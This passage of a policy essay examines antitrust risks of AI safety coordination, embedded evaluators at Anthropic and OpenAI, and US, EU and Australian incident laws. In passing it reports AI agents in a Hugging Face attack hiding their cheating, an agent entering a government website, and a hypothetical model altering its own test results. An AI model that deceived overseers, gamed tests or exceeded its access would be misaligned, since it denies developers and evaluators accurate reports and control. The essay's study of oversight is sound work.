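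A month earlier, Ferguson had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious", and Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he cited their nearly weekly releases as a sign of health. Amodei sees much the same pace as the danger, so he and Ferguson, whose job is to protect competition, will not easily agree on an exemption, even if both are sincere.

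Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had called the leading labs a cartel, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" shouldn't write the rules behind a waiver. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, raised a related objection to Amodei's proposed law. Ya Libnan quotes his argument that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell one family of models, while companies that make many small custom models can't. For example, if an audit cost $5 million per model, auditing one model would take half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million in sales, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a lab with $50 billion in sales. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies would address much of Sacks's objection.

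*The “Safety” Cartel*, from the commentary newsletter AI Central, makes the charge more specific by arguing that a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences when its competitors' models can pass. Its main example is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical software. Members exchanged technical information and had a model that outsiders couldn't get. The security reason for limiting access to a model so good at hacking was obvious, but a software company outside the group had to protect its products without the tool its competitors were using.

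The charge is strongest against joint thresholds, expensive tests and agreed delays, and much weaker against warnings. A jailbreak report doesn't keep anyone out of the market unless only the members of a club receive it. The Frontier Model Forum could reduce that problem by passing urgent warnings to non-member developers such as Mistral and Cohere. Mondaq similarly advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, leave out commercially sensitive information, keep making their own decisions and check whether they are excluding anyone.

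Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". That claim goes beyond the public evidence. In any case, antitrust law is mostly concerned with an agreement's effect on the market.

### A lawsuit and missing guidance

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible harm to paying subscribers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint has no leaked emails or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's public response as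 an acceptance, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption shows they meant to go ahead anyway. If judges accepted this argument, a company would take a legal risk just by asking in public whether a plan was lawful.

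The case looks difficult to win. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that plaintiffs can't simply show that competitors acted alike and assert a conspiracy. Several chief executives who praise an essay have not obviously agreed to anything, particularly when the essay set no thresholds or dates. Google then released four Gemini models that autumn. But the companies still have to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal documents, and their executives will probably say less to each other in the meantime.

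The suit also shows a weakness in relying on friendly officials. With new guidance, the labs would know what the Justice Department and the FTC intend to do. The guidance might persuade a judge, but only Congress could stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

The labs don't have up-to-date guidance either. The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal and later said it had left millions of businesses "in the dark". The agencies opened an inquiry into replacements in February 2026 and took comments until May. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief wanted clear and stable guidance, according to a March report (Eichelberger, 2026, *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says*). Neither the new guidelines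 nor the AI update that Woodward mentioned seem to have appeared by early December.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published on 17 November 2026, most of the antitrust specialists consulted opposed a formal exemption. Many wanted guidance, for instance through a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. The labs could request such a letter now, without waiting for Congress. One specialist said industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another doubted that officials should weigh safety against competition, since the 1978 engineers' case may forbid it. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose its own contributors and gave no count of the answers, so they can't be taken as representative of the profession.

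Felstead points out that a law requiring every lab to stop at a certain threshold would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey the same law aren't conspiring. This is a practical argument for the legislation Amodei proposed in November, and it applies even if the labs trust one another completely. Such a law would do little for everyday warnings, which depend more on labs being willing to send them than on new legislation.

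For now, the labs are sticking to the safer kinds of exchange. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models again, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). It would cover only models already on sale, and each company would promise not to keep the other's data. Elon Musk has suggested that rivals test each other's models before release, but the labs' lawyers have the least guidance on testing at that stage.

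## Who can check a lab's decision and hold it to account

Rival labs can warn one another, but none can make another act on a warning. Outsiders who check AI labs can mostly only inspect them and publish what they find, and the lab usually sets the terms of both. By comparison, a food inspector in many cities can walk into a restaurant's kitchen, post its rating on the door, close the restaurant and have the owner fined.

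The powers to see a lab's tests, publish findings, stop a release and impose fines are each much less effective without the others. If officials can stop a release but can't see the tests, they have to trust the lab or block models without evidence. An evaluator who sees the tests but can't publish can only tell the lab what she found, and the lab may already know. A fine comes after the harm, so it works mainly by making managers more careful beforehand.

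### Four tests for an answer

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask three questions of every lab. The first is who inside the lab can stop a decision, and who answers for approving one. The second is who outside the lab checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree. The third is what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it.

An acceptable answer must include the name of the person responsible for the decision, the date the arrangement takes effect, a number that someone else could measure, and a stop mechanism that somebody has used or has tested in front of an independent observer. A lab that has never used or tested its stop mechanism can say so instead.

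Public information about OpenAI meets only some of these tests. The date when the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra is public, but outsiders don't know who made the decision. A job title wouldn't be enough, because the tests require a person whom others can question afterwards. Zico Kolter testified that his committee had formally requested a delay twice, but his testimony doesn't give the dates or the models.

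Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures, including the record of decisions described earlier, which would name whoever overrode a warning. A review would then judge how that person made the decision rather than the outcome. If it judged outcomes, managers might avoid difficult decisions, as a surgeon might refuse the sickest patients to keep his death rate low.

Another measure is a supervisor inside each lab who, unlike an evaluator, could halt a training run above a set size, the release of a model above a set level of ability, or the use of agents outside a sealed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive. She would take any concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

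The last measure is two published times for each new model: how long the lab took to build it, and how long an independent team took to finish a review whose contents the team had fixed beforehand. Suppose a lab produces a new generation every 60 days and one team needs 90 days to review each. After 360 days, the lab has built six generations and the team has reviewed four. Rosenbacke and colleagues call such a backlog "review debt". They don't claim any particular ratio is dangerous, since a review's speed doesn't show how good it is. They want each lab to state in advance which checks it must finish before it takes the next step.

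A lab could publish its records and numbers without waiting for anyone, because they show who decides, not how to build a model. The power to stop a lab would require a contract with an outsider and would take effect only once enough labs had signed, much like the groundwater agreement that Ostrom studied. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a lab facing a costly stop can withdraw, so they want a law to follow.

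Rosenbacke and colleagues support this argument mainly with a list of fifty older mechanisms, such as juries, quarantine and product recalls, rather than with measurements. Nearly all of these mechanisms began as one rule that somebody adopted without waiting for others. But Rosenbacke and colleagues chose the examples themselves, so the list can't show how many similar rules never developed further. Some examples are also weak. The Catholic Church named saints much faster after 1983, when it stripped the "devil's advocate" of his power, but John Paul II may simply have wanted more saints. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions.

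One of their own examples also shows that a power to stop may not be enough. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its broad powers over the bank. But the regulator never took the most drastic step, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

The four tests are still useful, because anyone can apply them to a company's announcement.

### METR inside Anthropic

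Until recently, outside evaluators worked under tight restrictions. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, with access to its raw reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what it wrote. Evaluators often had little time, too. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and the non-profit Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

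Dario Amodei's promise in September to admit embedded evaluators was meant to change this, but negotiations were difficult. In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing their trade secrets. Anthropic then became more flexible, according to a person quoted in a Reuters story carried by CNA.

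On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff now have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors, though they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

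Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. METR has promised to describe openly the scope, access and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

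Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at this level and is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still ask for redactions.

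Anthropic does this because it wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything behind them. Some of the evidence would help criminals or competitors. An evaluator can read the evidence and tell the public what it implies.

### What METR could say in November

On 5 November, METR published two reports that show how this can work. Neither came from the embedded programme; Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the work was separate and had begun earlier. But METR had extensive access for both, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information.

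METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

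McCandlish accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. He defended them by saying that explaining the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but they also mean that the public is likely to see less of the evidence for findings that matter more to competition between labs.

In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR, an outsider, had read the private version of Anthropic's report and then publicly disagreed with the lab. Under the terms of the June evaluation, OpenAI could have prevented such a public disagreement.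 Anthropic still decided for itself how to respond.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman had matched Amodei's pledge in September and promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would admit assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes its pilot with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to look for deception and manipulation. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce writes that this arrangement isn't comparable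 to employee-level access.

Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because some dangers arise before a release. It also can't stop a release itself. However, its complete, unredacted report will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to do so. Transluce can also take a complaint about access or redactions to that committee.

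Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to check whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice if a model did so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an unusual rule about conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo over lunch that her team retrained a model after it failed a test, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

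In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose what to look for there. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work.

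Critics have pointed out that the terms of OpenAI's new AI safety program fall short of its promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She objects that the scopes are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably deter an engineer worried about her own manager.

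OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, but the company had since dismissed him and two other employees who worked on safety. He has inside knowledge and also a reason to resent OpenAI, but the published terms support him on the narrower point that the access is not employee-like.

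OpenAI's arrangement is a real improvement in how much time evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues sort evaluations by length, and their longest category starts at 20 working days. Six weeks is about 30 working days, though Transluce's six weeks will include Christmas.

OpenAI is right that labs have no agreed standard, but several drafts exist. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator can only question the model and read its answers. At the highest, she can examine and retrain the model, and has comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested it. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes AVERI's scheme, which has four levels of assurance. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI. A lab would tell the public more by naming a level from either scheme than by promising "deep access".

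Evaluators may also need to keep their questions secret from a lab, because a lab that sees them could train its model to pass. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on a test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who evaluates them. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team, officially to screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A lab that shows outsiders its most valuable secrets needs a check like this, but it could also use the check to keep out a persistent critic.

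Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over much of what the investigators examine. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

Evaluators differ in their financial ties to the labs. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Other evaluators are commercial businesses. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. Anthropic is also working with Accenture, a consultancy that partners with it to sell Claude to other companies. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally, so Anthropic will have to explain how Accenture meets that standard.

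Refusing payment doesn't by itself make METR independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

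He was writing in September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms. METR's published disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it can be frank despite the ties. But his point about revocation still stands, because METR knows that Anthropic decides whether to invite it back.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that labs pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would hire evaluators. A lab that disliked a report then couldn't cut the evaluators' pay, but it could stop contributing to the fund unless a law or contract prevented it.

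Because the field is small, the same evaluators may also work for competing labs. METR will have staff inside two direct competitors, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them. OpenAI's protocol includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Strict rules would protect the labs' secrets but leave fewer qualified people to do the work.

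### The White House accord

Both companies have also made commitments to the US government. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six companies promised to have internal safety controls and outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as support for this commitment. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge.

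Officials met the companies on 3 December and set some dates, as CNA (2026) reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review whether it is complying.

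The milestones have dates, which the accord lacked in September, but they don't require a named decision owner, a published number or a stop. The timetable is also odd. The companies have 28 days to hire an auditor, and the board committee will meet at most a month or so later, before the auditor is likely to have finished much. The minimum standards are due by the day the committee meets.

A board committee can check a lab's decisions if its members are secure in their posts. But Mark Zuckerberg can replace the directors at Meta, and Elon Musk can do the same at SpaceX, so a committee that told either of them to stop might soon be replaced. The White House hasn't announced a penalty for companies that miss a deadline under the accord, or said that auditors may publish what they find. In this respect, the accord resembles the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years.

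### What the law requires

Laws can give outsiders powers that labs don't give them. California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers, already applies, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January.

| Law or proposal | Who must report | What they report, and to whom | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; a danger to life to an authority within 24 hours | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
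| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents to the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| European Union, AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
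| Australia, proposal | Frontier AI companies operating there | Incidents to the government "rapidly" | No date yet | "Significant", with no figure yet |

For a lab with $50 billion in annual sales, an American fine of $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue. A European fine of 3% of sales would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times as much. The American laws probably work more through publicity and the fear of further lawsuits than through fines.

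A reporting deadline also applies only to events that meet the law's definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can also count, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face might qualify as deception, because the agents tried to hide their cheating. The Medicare access, which injured nobody, probably wouldn't count. Even if it did, OpenAI would have reported it to officials in California, not to the Australian agency whose website its agent had entered.

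SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a lab to hire an outside auditor, but Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large developers. Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state's attorney general would license private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Certification would be voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could choose not to apply. The private bodies might also compete for customers by being lenient, unless the attorney general was willing to withdraw their licences.

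The European law is the only one in the table that clearly includes a power to stop. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market, but an order to withdraw a model comes after release, which is too late for an open-weight model. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access.

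Australia's plan would go further than the American laws if parliament passes it in full. Piper Alderman lists six proposed duties, including independent evaluation of models and published safety frameworks. The Australian AI Safety Institute would give the new regulator technical help. The government hasn't yet decided which companies to cover, how evaluators could inspect a model without exposing its owner's secrets, or whether directors could face personal penalties. Personal penalties would come close to what Rosenbacke and colleagues want from a decision owner.

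Governments can also use more general laws. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, he claims that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and that the company put growth ahead of safety. A court may take years to rule on these allegations. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, which may let the public see information that no evaluator was free to publish.

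### Where each power is missing

| | See | Publish | Stop | Punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's leaders | Whatever their staff notice and report | Whatever they choose | Their own models | Their own staff |
| An open-source project's maintainers | All the proposed code | Everything | A change, but not existing copies | They can ban an account |
| The Frontier Model Forum | What its members send | General findings | Nothing | No known penalty |
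| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what an employee sees | Its findings, with redactions | Nothing | Only Anthropic's reputation |

Suppose METR discovers, two days before Anthropic plans to release its next model, that the model has been altering its own test results. METR can tell the Anthropic staff it works with and start writing a report, but Anthropic must have time to ask for redactions, so the report will probably come out after the release. If Anthropic's leaders think METR is wrong, the release goes ahead. Anthropic could warn its rivals through the Frontier Model Forum, but the Forum can't require it to, and the rivals couldn't block the release either. The European Commission could later order the model off the EU market. California could fine Anthropic if it had broken its published framework or hidden an incident that the law covers.

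On Wednesday, only Anthropic's own leaders could stop the release. They might well do so, and METR's presence would make it more embarrassing not to. A contract could let METR delay a release by two weeks, after which an independent body would have to confirm or lift the delay. This would provide most of the missing outside check without giving METR a permanent veto. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such an arrangement. It is also unclear whether SAFA, the planned industry body, would provide this check, because its enforcement powers are not settled.

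An open-source project has the opposite problem. Anyone can see the code and criticise it publicly, as the student who questioned the change to myNetwork did, and a maintainer can refuse the change. But a maintainer can't punish anyone outside the project, and a banned contributor can return under another name.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once a model's parameters are public, there is no company for a supervisor to work inside. They leave the open-source community to decide what form independent challenge should take. For models from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek, a partial answer is for a supervisor to work inside the company until it publishes the parameters. For a volunteer collective, the nearest equivalent to that supervisor may be whoever provides the computing. BigScience's supercomputer committee, for example, had its veto before there was a model to copy.
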